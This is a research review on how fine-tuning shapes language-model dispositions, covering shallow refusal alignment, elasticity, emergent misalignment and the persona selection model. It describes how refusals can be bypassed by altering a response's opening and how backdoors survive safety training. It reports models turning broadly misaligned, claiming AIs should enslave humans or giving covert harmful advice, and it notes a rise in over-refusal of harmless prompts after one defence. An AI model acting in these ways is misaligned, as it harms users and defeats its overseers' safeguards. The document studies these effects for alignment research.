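In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied transformers small enough that they knew exactly what pretraining had taught. For their main task, they pretrained a model on strings from an artificial grammar, where it learned, among other things, to count the letter a. Then they fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some runs, they gave every fine-tuning string exactly one more b than a, so the model could either learn to count b's or take a shortcut by counting a's and adding one.

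The second solution is to keep the old ability, counting a's, and add one to get the number of b's. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. When pretraining had included almost no counting of b's (about one sample in a thousand), the fine-tuned models did well only on test strings where this shortcut worked, so they were probably still counting a's. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old count and damaged the new one. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one quantity from a layer's activations, could still find the number of a's inside the fine-tuned network.

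The revival test, called reverse fine-tuning, trains the model on its original task again and counts the steps until it succeeds. Any model can learn to count a's eventually, so the test needs a baseline, which was a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining. Models that had seen plenty of b-counting before fine-tuning recovered their old skill in 100 to 1,000 steps, after 10,000 steps of training away from it. Models that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000. The baseline took about 4,500, and only with a larger learning rate. So the models had kept the old skill, but in the shortcut models, where the wrapper is clearest, recovering it took about two-thirds as many steps as learning it fresh. Those 3,000 steps are many more than the "few gradient steps" in the paper's abstract.

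They ran a similar test on small language models that write children's stories. Pretraining had included stories with a twist, and fine-tuning then taught the models to leave twists out. After one of the fine-tuning methods, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never seen a twist. Both models then trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model put a twist in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

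These results depend on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues used rates of a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining average, which are typical of fine-tuning. In transformers they had compiled from a counting program, the larger rate did change which letters the network attended to, provided the data offered no shortcut. Gradient descent seems to produce a wrapper when it takes small steps and an easy solution is nearby.

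Although the ability survives fine-tuning, a model that can write twists but never does, on any prompt, has a different disposition from one that writes them freely. The wrapper result shows that such a change can be reversed with little further training, not that the change was only apparent.

*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) later found something similar in full-sized assistants. Sharma and Trivedi run a fine-tuned model and its base version on the same input, replace the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, and let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the computation. The output was usually fluent text of the kind the base model writes, even though fine-tuning never trained those layers on the base model's activations. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice went back to giving safe advice.

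The depth at which this happens varies a lot. For refusals, the model was halfway back to its base version's rate when the substitution came about 31% of the way through the network in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, 58% in Qwen 2.5 14B, 75% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 88% in a Tülu 3 model trained with SFT. In the first two, more than two-thirds of the fine-tuned layers were still running and did not restore the behaviour. (About half of the altered Llama 2 7B's responses were unusable, so its figure is less secure.)

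Some behaviours take many more fine-tuned layers to install in a base model than to remove from a fine-tuned one, so Sharma and Trivedi warn against concluding that the change from fine-tuning sits in the early layers. It would be just as wrong to conclude that the change was small.

 Later layers that had changed a great deal would still fail if they depended on a signal from earlier ones.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

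Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the change in the model's output. They compared an aligned model with its base version, one token position at a time, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position k of a response y to a prompt x, it is

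KLₖ = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) · log [ p_aligned(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of a response, "I" and "Here", and safety training raises the probability of "I" from 0.10 to 0.95. The divergence is then about 2.9 bits. If at some later position training only moves a probability from 0.55 to 0.60, the divergence is less than 0.01 bits.

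This comparison requires giving both models the same text. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a response that complied. If a model has a thorough disposition against helping, its predictions should differ from its base version's all the way through such a response. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on, where the aligned model predicted nearly what the base model did.

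A second experiment shows why changing the opening is enough to pass an ordinary safety test. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests. When its response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma 7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining text contains few refusals followed by help, so the base model continues a refusal once it has begun. The aligned Llama model began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

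Such a model fails the context test because it refuses reliably when it starts a response in the usual way, but much less reliably when something changes the opening.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by complying and then stop. In RL, once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely begins by complying, so training has almost no such responses to correct. When they added examples that begin by complying and then refuse, the divergence at later positions grew.

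### Why later tokens learn so little

Two papers from 2026 try to derive this pattern from the mathematics of training. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from the expected harm of a finished response given its first t tokens:

hₜ = E[Harm(y) | y₁ … yₜ]

Young proves that position t contributes to the training gradient only through the covariance between hₜ, the expected harm given the tokens through t, and the gradient of log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁). At the first token, "I" might lower the expected harm to 0.01 and "Here" might raise it to 0.99, so the gradient is large. Forty tokens into a refusal, every plausible next word leaves the expected harm at 0.01, so the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing. On this account, a shallow change is the best solution to the standard objective, and more data or longer training won't deepen it.

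The model's behaviour at a token position may change even if that position contributes nothing to training. Young's analysis of where training settles treats each position as having its own parameters, but a real transformer uses the same weights at every position, so something learned at the first token could carry over to the fortieth without any training signal there. Qi and colleagues' measurements suggest that little carried over in Llama 2 and Gemma, but this is an empirical finding about those models and has not been proved in general.

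Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* by looking at the base model. If the base model is already almost certain of each next token once a refusal is under way, SFT and DPO get very small gradients from those tokens. Their proof assumes this near-certainty, but in the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled at around 0.5. The proof's bound rules out very little at that probability, though the explanation is still plausible as a tendency.

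*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration on early tokens to autoregressive training itself, regardless of the alignment method. The pattern isn't confined to refusals, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues find in *Shallow Preference Signals* that what distinguishes the better response in preference data is also often in its early tokens.

Young's own remedy suggests that fine-tuned behaviour need not be a thin layer. It adds a penalty whenever the model, placed partway into a harmful response, fails to produce a word that starts a recovery. Once the response is certain to be harmful, the model does best under this penalty by adding a constant β to the log-odds of recovering. With β = 5, a 1% chance of recovery becomes 60%. The model still trains by gradient descent on next-token probabilities, but the objective now provides a training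 signal at every position.

### The pull of the larger dataset

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a more general explanation for why fine-tuned behaviour is a thin layer. They argue that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the distribution they learned in pretraining when they are fine-tuned further.

Their argument treats the model as a compressor. As in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' data method, text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store, so a lower training loss means a shorter file. The compression rate γ of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set used for further fine-tuning. Write k for |D₁|/|D₂| and l for |D₃|/|D₂|. The theorem says that as D₃ grows, the two rates change at very different speeds:

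dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

In words, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

Compression favours the larger dataset because each extra bit per token there adds more to the total. Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment ten million, so that k is 100,000. One extra bit per token on the alignment data would add ten million bits, as would only 0.00001 extra bits per token on the pretraining data. A compressor that has to make room for new data therefore keeps the total smallest by compressing the alignment data less well. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that sends its resources to the metropolis before the villages, and to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker one further.

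The proof's main assumption is that the probabilities of the possible responses in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few common responses and a long tail of rare ones, and that all the datasets have the same parameters. Ji and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory.

Two other problems with the argument seem at least as important. The theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, whereas real training goes through them in sequence. During the last stage only D₃ produces gradients, so the pretraining text can affect the model only through the weights it left behind. There is also a problem with the sign. The theorem uses a normalised rate, log M − γ, which by this definition rises when compression improves, but the paper treats a higher value as worse compression. The mathematics supports the ratio k better than it supports the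 claim that the alignment data loses out, and support for that claim has to come from the experiments.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and trained each on text generated by the others. Training a checkpoint towards an earlier one gave a lower loss than training it towards a later one in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes very small (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In another experiment, they trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on a small number of negative ones. The share of positive text fell quickly at first and then levelled off, a pattern they call rebound.

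The initial fall was steeper in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in versions with 4 billion and 0.5 billion. In TinyLlama, a small open model, it was steeper in checkpoints with more pretraining, over a range of 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. Elasticity predicts both results, but larger and better-trained models also tend to learn more from each example, so they might pick up any new style faster, including one that pretraining had not favoured.

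*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning left traces in a model even after its behaviour had returned to its starting score. The model still gave the text from its first round of fine-tuning a higher average log-probability (−2.87 per token) than a model that hadn't been through that round (−3.00). A pull towards pretraining doesn't by itself explain these traces.

### A judgement of harm that outlasts the opening

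Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, examined what a model's activations still encode well into a response. They took harmful and benign responses and paused every 25 tokens to insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A linear probe on the activations at that marker separated harmful responses from benign ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. It still worked up to 2,500 tokens into a response, on benchmarks it had not been trained on, and required no change to the model's weights. A probe on the latest word of the response did clearly worse.

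When the same models were left to continue, they rarely changed course. They could tell harmful content from harmless content but, at that depth, had hardly any tendency to act on the difference. The ability may not come from safety training, since a base model's training data already includes plenty about what is dangerous. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use.

But the models did use it when Zhang and colleagues let them continue from the inserted marker. Most of the well-aligned ones then refused more than 95% of the time, no matter how long the response already was. This suggests that safety training had given the models a strong but narrow disposition to refuse, which showed itself at the start of a turn, and that the marker recreated that condition.

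Training can partly extend a model's ability to refuse after it has begun a harmful response. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained, as Qi and colleagues had proposed, on examples in which a harmful response turns into a refusal partway through. At 500 tokens into a harmful response, this version refused in 47–61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary version refused in at most 1.3%. The protection weakened as the harmful responses got longer, so the model had not learned to recover from every point in a response.

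### Moving the decision

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept in *ShallowDefend* that a short stretch of text determines the rest of the response, and they change what that stretch contains. Their model first assesses in writing what the user wants, then writes a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. In the simplest version, RL rewards the model when the decision matches the known nature of the conversation.

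They then measured per-token KL between the model before and after this training, with the same instructions in both cases. The divergence, previously concentrated in the first few tokens, now spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe responses on five sets of multi-turn conversations was 59.9% originally, 66.3% with the instructions alone and 90.4% after training. The model also wrongly refused more harmless prompts that sound alarming, with refusals rising from 10% to 20% on one set and from 30% to 54% on another.

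This doesn't make the change deep in Qi and colleagues' sense, because the trained and untrained models still converge once the decision has been written. Training only on the text up to the decision still made the replies safer. Removing the decision line while keeping the assessment did more damage than any other change Ma and colleagues tried. The result fits Young's account fairly well. The effect of training is concentrated where the outcome is decided, which in an ordinary refusal is the first few words.

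### Fine-tuning, or the way refusals were trained?

Refusing is an unusual thing to teach because the outcome depends on one choice at the start of the response, and the base model can write the rest. Many other dispositions don't depend on a single early choice. A model that flags its guesses, for example, has to choose again each time it makes a claim, so a score for honest flagging would depend on words throughout the response. If Young is right, per-token KL should then stay high well past the opening. Testing this would be fairly easy, and we would learn more about dispositions in general than from another study of refusals.

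Different ways of training a model to refuse can also produce different patterns across its layers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse using ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is harmful, and a form of preference training. They then measured how strongly each layer separated harmful from harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this separation peaked in the middle-to-late layers after ordinary SFT and preference training, but rose gradually across the network after training on reasoning. Depth here refers to layers rather than tokens. The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is the closer one, since they differed mainly in whether the examples included reasoning, while preference training used a different, smaller set of prompts. Preference training gave the lowest rates of harmful compliance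 on nearly every test, so the models with the more gradual pattern were not the safest.

The few-tokens result looks like a product of how developers trained refusals, but that training doesn't explain the wrappers Jain and colleagues found in letter counting or the elasticity Ji and colleagues found in film reviews. Those results concern how easily further training reverses a change, and the position of a decision in a response doesn't explain them. They may reflect something broader about small updates to large networks, but the evidence for that comes from toy models, low learning rates and a theorem with strong assumptions.

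The backdoors that survived safety training are also a counterexample to the broad claim that fine-tuned behaviour gives way easily. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists them among its evidence that post-training alignment is "fundamentally shallow", but the backdoors were themselves created by fine-tuning. If fine-tuned behaviour always gave way easily, safety training should have removed them. One likely reason it didn't is that it seldom included the trigger, and so did little to change how the model responded to it.

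## The view that fine-tuning selects a character, so a small amount can change much

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, and a model that predicts it well must predict how each would continue. A patient teacher, an angry forum user and the villain of a novel would continue the same sentence differently. On the third view, fine-tuning changes which of these characters answers the user. A character has many traits, so training on one trait can bring in others that are absent from the fine-tuning data.

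Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named this view and stated it most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit earlier writers with the idea. They call the character that answers users "the Assistant" and distinguish it from the network that produces it, much as a reader distinguishes a character in a novel from the author.

The formal statement of *the persona selection model* has four parts. First, pretraining teaches the model a probability distribution over personas, including various possible versions of the Assistant. Second, each later training example acts as evidence, raising the probability of personas that would have given that response and lowering that of the rest. Third, the result is still a distribution, so chance and the prompt affect which Assistant appears in a given conversation. Fourth, to predict what an AI assistant will do, one should ask what the Assistant,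 as the trained model represents it, would do.

Marks and colleagues concede that fine-tuning can teach abilities that no character in the pretraining text had, such as using the syntax for calling a software tool. They also accept that the Assistant may differ between contexts and that the model can fall out of character altogether. These concessions make the view more believable but also harder to refute.

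### Why one trait brings others with it

The update on evidence follows Bayes' rule. For a character c, a prompt x and a response y in the training data,

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, c) · p(c)

A character's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance that it would have given the training response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant could be one of only three characters, and that training shows it adding a security flaw to a user's code without telling the user.

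| | Careful assistant | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of writing such a flaw | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Probability after one example | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| After two examples | 0.3% | 26% | 73% |
| After three examples | under 0.01% | 7% | 93% |

If someone now asks this model for advice about a marriage, the saboteur will probably answer, although none of the three examples mentioned marriage.

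The outcome depends heavily on the second row. If careless programmers also wrote such flaws half the time, the examples could not distinguish them from saboteurs. The model would end up about 90% careless and 10% malicious however many examples it was trained on, so it would write bad code, but mostly with good intentions.

Real training is much slower than this, because gradient descent takes small steps and a thousand examples of the same trick aren't a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Marks and colleagues think the literal version, that fine-tuning is conditioning a predictor on new data, goes somewhat beyond the evidence. But the looser version explains some odd results. In one they cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States had 38 states.

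### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence for this view is the original study of emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues published in early 2025. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the researchers adapted an existing dataset to get 6,000 examples, each with a request for code and a response that contained a security flaw. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the study, Owain Evans says that the user is something of a novice and that the response never discloses the flaw.

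The training was modest. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* repeated the GPT-4o run with the original settings, making one pass over the data at four examples per step, or about 1,500 gradient steps.

Betley and colleagues then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to code. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it answered that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of open-ended questions about 20% of the time after this training and never before it. Training on only 500 different examples produced little misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that, among the models Betley and colleagues studied, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model.

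The study had two controls. One model trained on the same requests, but with secure code in the responses. Another trained on the same insecure responses, but with requests that asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither model showed misalignment.

The secure-code control shows that not all fine-tuning on code has this effect. The educational control matters more because it kept the responses the same and changed only the reason for them. If fine-tuning taught only what to write, both models should have learned the same thing. On the persona view, a flaw is evidence of a malicious or incompetent author only if nobody asked for it. Writing one on request is evidence only that the author follows instructions.

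The control also counts against a rival explanation from the replication group, which is close to the thin-layer view. On their account, safety training had suppressed the model's older tendency to give harmful answers, and the new training removed that suppression. But if so, training on the same insecure code should remove it whether or not the user asked for such code, and in the educational version, where the user did ask, it didn't.

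That argument doesn't account for the difference in loss between the two datasets. A model assigns insecure code a higher probability when someone has asked for it. If a flawed line has a probability of 0.01 without the request and 0.5 with it, the request reduces the loss on that line from 6.6 bits to 1 bit. The educational model may therefore have received a much weaker training signal, and stayed aligned because its weights changed less. In a fairer comparison, the educational model would be trained until its weights had changed as much as the other model's.

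Evidence from inside the network supports the persona view somewhat more directly. Marks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers looked for features (patterns of activation that represent a concept) that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening this feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour.

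### Why the general change comes more easily than the narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why it usually doesn't. GPT-4o wrote their training data, which paired harmless questions on one topic with subtly wrong answers. All the models they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned. (A single rank-1 adapter can be enough, and in some runs the change came suddenly.)

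Researchers subtracted a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average activations on aligned responses from those on misaligned ones. The difference is a list of 5,120 numbers that defines a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction to a normal model's activations produced misaligned answers, and removing it from a misaligned model's activations restored aligned ones. The same direction worked on models trained on different datasets, so different kinds of bad advice seem to change the model in much the same way.

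To get a model that was bad only at medicine, Soligo and colleagues first tried mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other topics. This didn't work, which is a little surprising on the persona view, since good advice elsewhere should count against a malicious character. They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = (loss on bad medical advice) + λ · (KL divergence from the original model on other topics)

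The constant λ sets how heavily training penalizes changes outside medicine. A narrow solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't produce it. Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions on three measures.

- Efficiency is how far an update lowers the training loss for a given size of weight change. The general solution lowers it further.
- Stability is how little the training loss suffers when someone disturbs the update. The general solution suffers less.
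- Significance is how much an update of a given size alters the model's predictions on pretraining text. The general solution alters them more.

The efficiency result is surprising because the broader change in behaviour needs a smaller change in the weights than the narrow one. A likely reason is that the narrow model has to learn both the bad advice and a rule about when to give it, while the general model doesn't need the rule. Gradient descent starts from an update of zero, so it tends to reach the solution with the smaller weight change first.

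Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't used them to predict a new case. They also didn't run any pretraining experiments, so the connection to pretraining remains a hypothesis. But their misaligned models do look like a stock character. The models' answers include crude sexism, claims that AIs are superior, and advice to doctors to perform unnecessary operations for money. These are logically unrelated, but a villain in a story might well say all three.

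### Building the link before the fine-tuning

In these experiments the links between traits came from pretraining, and nobody knows which text created them. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created the links themselves. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated behaviours, in styles from encyclopedia entries to fiction. "Ducky", for example, explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. They trained a model on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. Then they fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour, and checked whether it also showed the second.

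The second behaviour never appeared after the documents alone or the fine-tuning alone. After both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, across three characters and two open models. For example, a model trained on rubber-duck science lessons told users with friendship troubles to let their friends go.

The second stage was the same in both cases, about 63 gradient steps on a rank-64 LoRA adapter at the standard settings. Its effect on the second behaviour ranged from none to nearly complete, depending on the model's earlier training data. The number of examples or steps in the fine-tuning run therefore could not explain the difference.

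The effect was also selective. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned one of the prepared models, Qwen3.5-9B, on similar behaviours that the documents had not linked to the second behaviour, such as explaining science like a schoolteacher. The second behaviour then appeared in 0% to 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after fine-tuning on the linked behaviours. When one set of documents linked behaviours A and B and another linked B and C, training on A produced C in 64% to 100% of responses.

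These results are probably cleaner than those pretraining would give, because the instructions for writing the documents explicitly included the link. For a character that loves owls and acacia trees, the instructions included the claim that anyone who prefers a different animal prefers a different tree. Part of the selectivity therefore came from the training text. Real text seldom states that people who write insecure code also want to harm humanity, so a model would have to infer the connection from many scattered cases.

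The links didn't always work in reverse. Training Qwen3.5-9B to discourage friendships produced no rubber-duck voice, while the other two characters' links worked at 97% and 100%. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the friendship examples, written in an ordinary voice, taught the model not to sound like a duck. That also fits the persona view, since an ordinary voice is evidence against Ducky, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

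### Assistants that take after people in stories

*Behavioral Couplings* trained the model to show the first behaviour itself. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), the behaviour appears during training only in stories the assistant writes about other people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character helps another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice.

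Afterwards, in ordinary conversations on topics absent from the stories, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of cases when the user turned rude and in none when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The stories averaged between 500 and 1,000 words, so at most about 100,000 words were enough to give the model a conditional tendency that contradicts its other training.

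Preferences carried over as well. In another set of stories, given to the open model Kimi K2.6, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets while its body language hinted at either pleasure or reluctance. When the researchers then offered the model a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after the stories hinting at pleasure, 16% after those hinting at reluctance, and 43% after neutral stories. The stories hinting at pleasure also raised its preference for logic puzzles over comforting films and books from 36% to 61%, though no story had mentioned either.

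After fine-tuning on stories, the assistant was more likely to adopt the habits of characters who resembled it. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. In half of each set, someone told the character not to do something, and the helpful characters then began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. When told not to do something, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it adopted the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'.

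The model had therefore learned both habits and associated each with a kind of character. An evaluation that used only the default prompt would mostly have found one of the habits.

The resemblance could also be unexpected. The assistant picked up a character's habit in 49.6% of conversations when the stories contained hints that the character had attended an elite university, and in 21.7% when the hints pointed to a less prestigious one. The stories were otherwise alike, and nobody had trained the assistant to think of itself as a university graduate.

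These results support the idea that the model represents the assistant as one character among many. But *Story Imprinting* argues that they complicate the persona selection model, because a story about two people isn't direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and no familiar type of person talks about bees whenever someone says "don't". The paper proposes that the model matches patterns in its internal state, so if its state in a chat resembles its state at the same point in a story, it continues as the story did.

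If fine-tuning only selects a character, a small dataset can bring in only combinations of traits that the model already associates with each other. Pattern matching would let the dataset attach almost any behaviour to an existing kind of character. The experiments on bees and crows favour pattern matching, though it's unclear how far they apply to ordinary training. When the researchers fine-tuned a base model on the stories mixed with text like its pretraining data, much less carried over.

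### Would the opposite result have fitted too?

In a LessWrong forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that its defenders could have explained the opposite findings equally well. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained but well-meaning, so if the language model had stayed benign after training on insecure code, the defenders could have counted that as support for the theory too.

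One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in this dataset don't look like honest mistakes. By the author's estimate, about a sixth of the examples include an unrequested command that gives every user of the machine full access to a file. Another example loads a patient's insurance details with a function documented as unsafe for untrusted data. The reader answered that careless programmers do such things every day.

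They disagree about the second row of the table above, which nobody has measured for a real model. Until someone does, the theory explains emergent misalignment without having predicted it. Soligo and colleagues report that experts also failed to predict it in a survey registered before the results came out. Hahm and colleagues' experiment is better evidence in this respect, because they took their hypothesis partly from the persona selection model and then tested it.

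### How broad is the misalignment?

Some readers of this research doubt that the observed misalignment is broad. The 20% rate for GPT-4o comes from a small set of questions that the researchers selected. The rate was about 6% on another 48 questions that the original study fixed in advance, which *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes as covering creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice. The later datasets of bad advice produce higher rates, but in both training and testing, people ask for advice in plain English. A model that goes from giving bad medical advice to giving bad marital advice has changed topic but is still doing the same kind of task.

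Fine-tuning may produce a misalignment rate of about 5% even without bad data. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning models on unusual but harmless preferences. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment were counted as misaligned. The misaligned share of coherent answers was 5.9% after training on odd aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Other researchers had found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. A defender of the persona view could say that odd tastes suggest an odd character, but that would make the view even harder to refute.

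*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a single rate captures the overall size of the effect fairly well, but can hide large differences between behaviours and make a loss of ability look like a change in conduct. These distinctions matter for the persona view because it predicts that traits should change together in the combinations that people or fictional characters have. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that the effect itself may partly reflect artefacts of the data and the tests.

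The author who replied on LessWrong agrees that broadly malicious behaviour is "quite rare" in these models and claims only that it is more common than before. So on the breadth test, training on insecure code did change the models' behaviour, but the change shows up infrequently. Most of the questions need only a single answer, so they don't test whether the character would last through a long task or act on what it professes.

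### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a role it could drop. At the other, it has no goals of its own and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. In between, a simple mechanism might select which character the network plays.

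They illustrate this last possibility with a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might have learned to play a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its answers would be the same in both cases, but we would expect more lying on other subjects only in the first.

Some of Marks and colleagues' own evidence counts against the purest form of the view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decided between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes, and asked it only to continue the user's text. In one example, the model gave the outcome it preferred a probability of 88% and the other outcome 1%. The base model usually put both near 50%. Training the Assistant had changed the model's predictions about events outside the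 Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues think the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but a network with preferences of its own would produce the same result.

### Where traits come from, and how much can change

According to both the persona view and the superficial alignment hypothesis, pretraining provides most of what fine-tuning draws on, and small datasets should be effective. Marks and colleagues cite the idea that later training mainly elicits what is already there as one reason to expect their account to be right, but they note that the evidence for this idea is mixed.

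Zhou and colleagues thought that a small dataset teaches the model which format and style to use and leaves most of its conduct alone. If fine-tuning selects a character, a small dataset can change more, because a character has aims and a degree of honesty as well as a style, and it acts on them in situations that the training never covered. Picking one character out of a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 bits of information, so an update can be tiny by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure and still change how the model behaves on almost every topic.

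On this account, the amount of fine-tuning needed depends on how probable the wanted character was before fine-tuning. A polite expert is common in pretraining text and should take very little. Marks and colleagues point out that other traits they would like an assistant to have, such as comfort with being switched off or with having no lasting memory, are rare in fiction. They recommend adding stories about characters with these traits to the training text, so that later fine-tuning can select such a character.

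## Whether an update of few parameters can change a disposition

If fine-tuning only has to select a character the model can already produce, a very small update might be enough to change how the model acts. Researchers have measured how small an update can be and still work, but mostly on single tasks with right and wrong answers, so applying their results to dispositions takes some care.

### Training in a random slice

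Every possible setting of a network's D weights is a point in a D-dimensional space. Ordinary training starts at one point and can move in any direction. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) instead let training move only within a random slice through the space, and added dimensions to the slice until it contained a good solution. They called the number of dimensions at which this first happens the problem's intrinsic dimension.

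The method trains a short list of d numbers, θ_d, and turns them into a change to all D weights:

θ = θ₀ + Pθ_d

Here θ₀ is the starting weights and P is a fixed random D by d matrix. The d numbers start at zero, so training begins from the original model.

Suppose a network has only three weights. If the good solutions form a plane, a random line through the starting point will almost certainly cross it, so one trained number is enough. If they form a line, a random line will almost certainly miss it, but a random plane will hit it, so training needs two numbers. In general, when the good solutions form a flat set of dimension s, a random slice meets it once d reaches D − s. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) uses this quantity, the co-dimension of the solution set, to make the idea precise. (Curved sets are harder, because a slice can miss them altogether.)

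A low intrinsic dimension therefore means there are many good solutions around the starting point. It doesn't measure how far the weights move to reach one, or what else changes along the way.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. They kept Li and colleagues' target of 90% of the score from training every weight, so if full training scores 85%, the target is 76.5%. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, an ordinary matrix P with d = 1,000 would take up 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that doesn't require storing the matrix. They trained each model in 100 slices, with d between 10 and 10,000, and tried four learning rates in each.

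RoBERTa-Large reached the target with 207 trained parameters on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and 774 on QQP, which asks the same about pairs of questions. QQP required fewer than four times as many parameters, though it has about a hundred times as many training examples. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 parameters on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. All four figures are upper bounds, since a better-chosen slice might reach the target with fewer parameters.

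The 90% target is easier to reach than it sounds because it is a share of the full fine-tuning score, not of the improvement. Suppose always guessing the more common answer scores 65% and full fine-tuning scores 85%. An update that scores 76.5% meets the target but gains only 11.5 of the 20 points that full fine-tuning added, a little over half.

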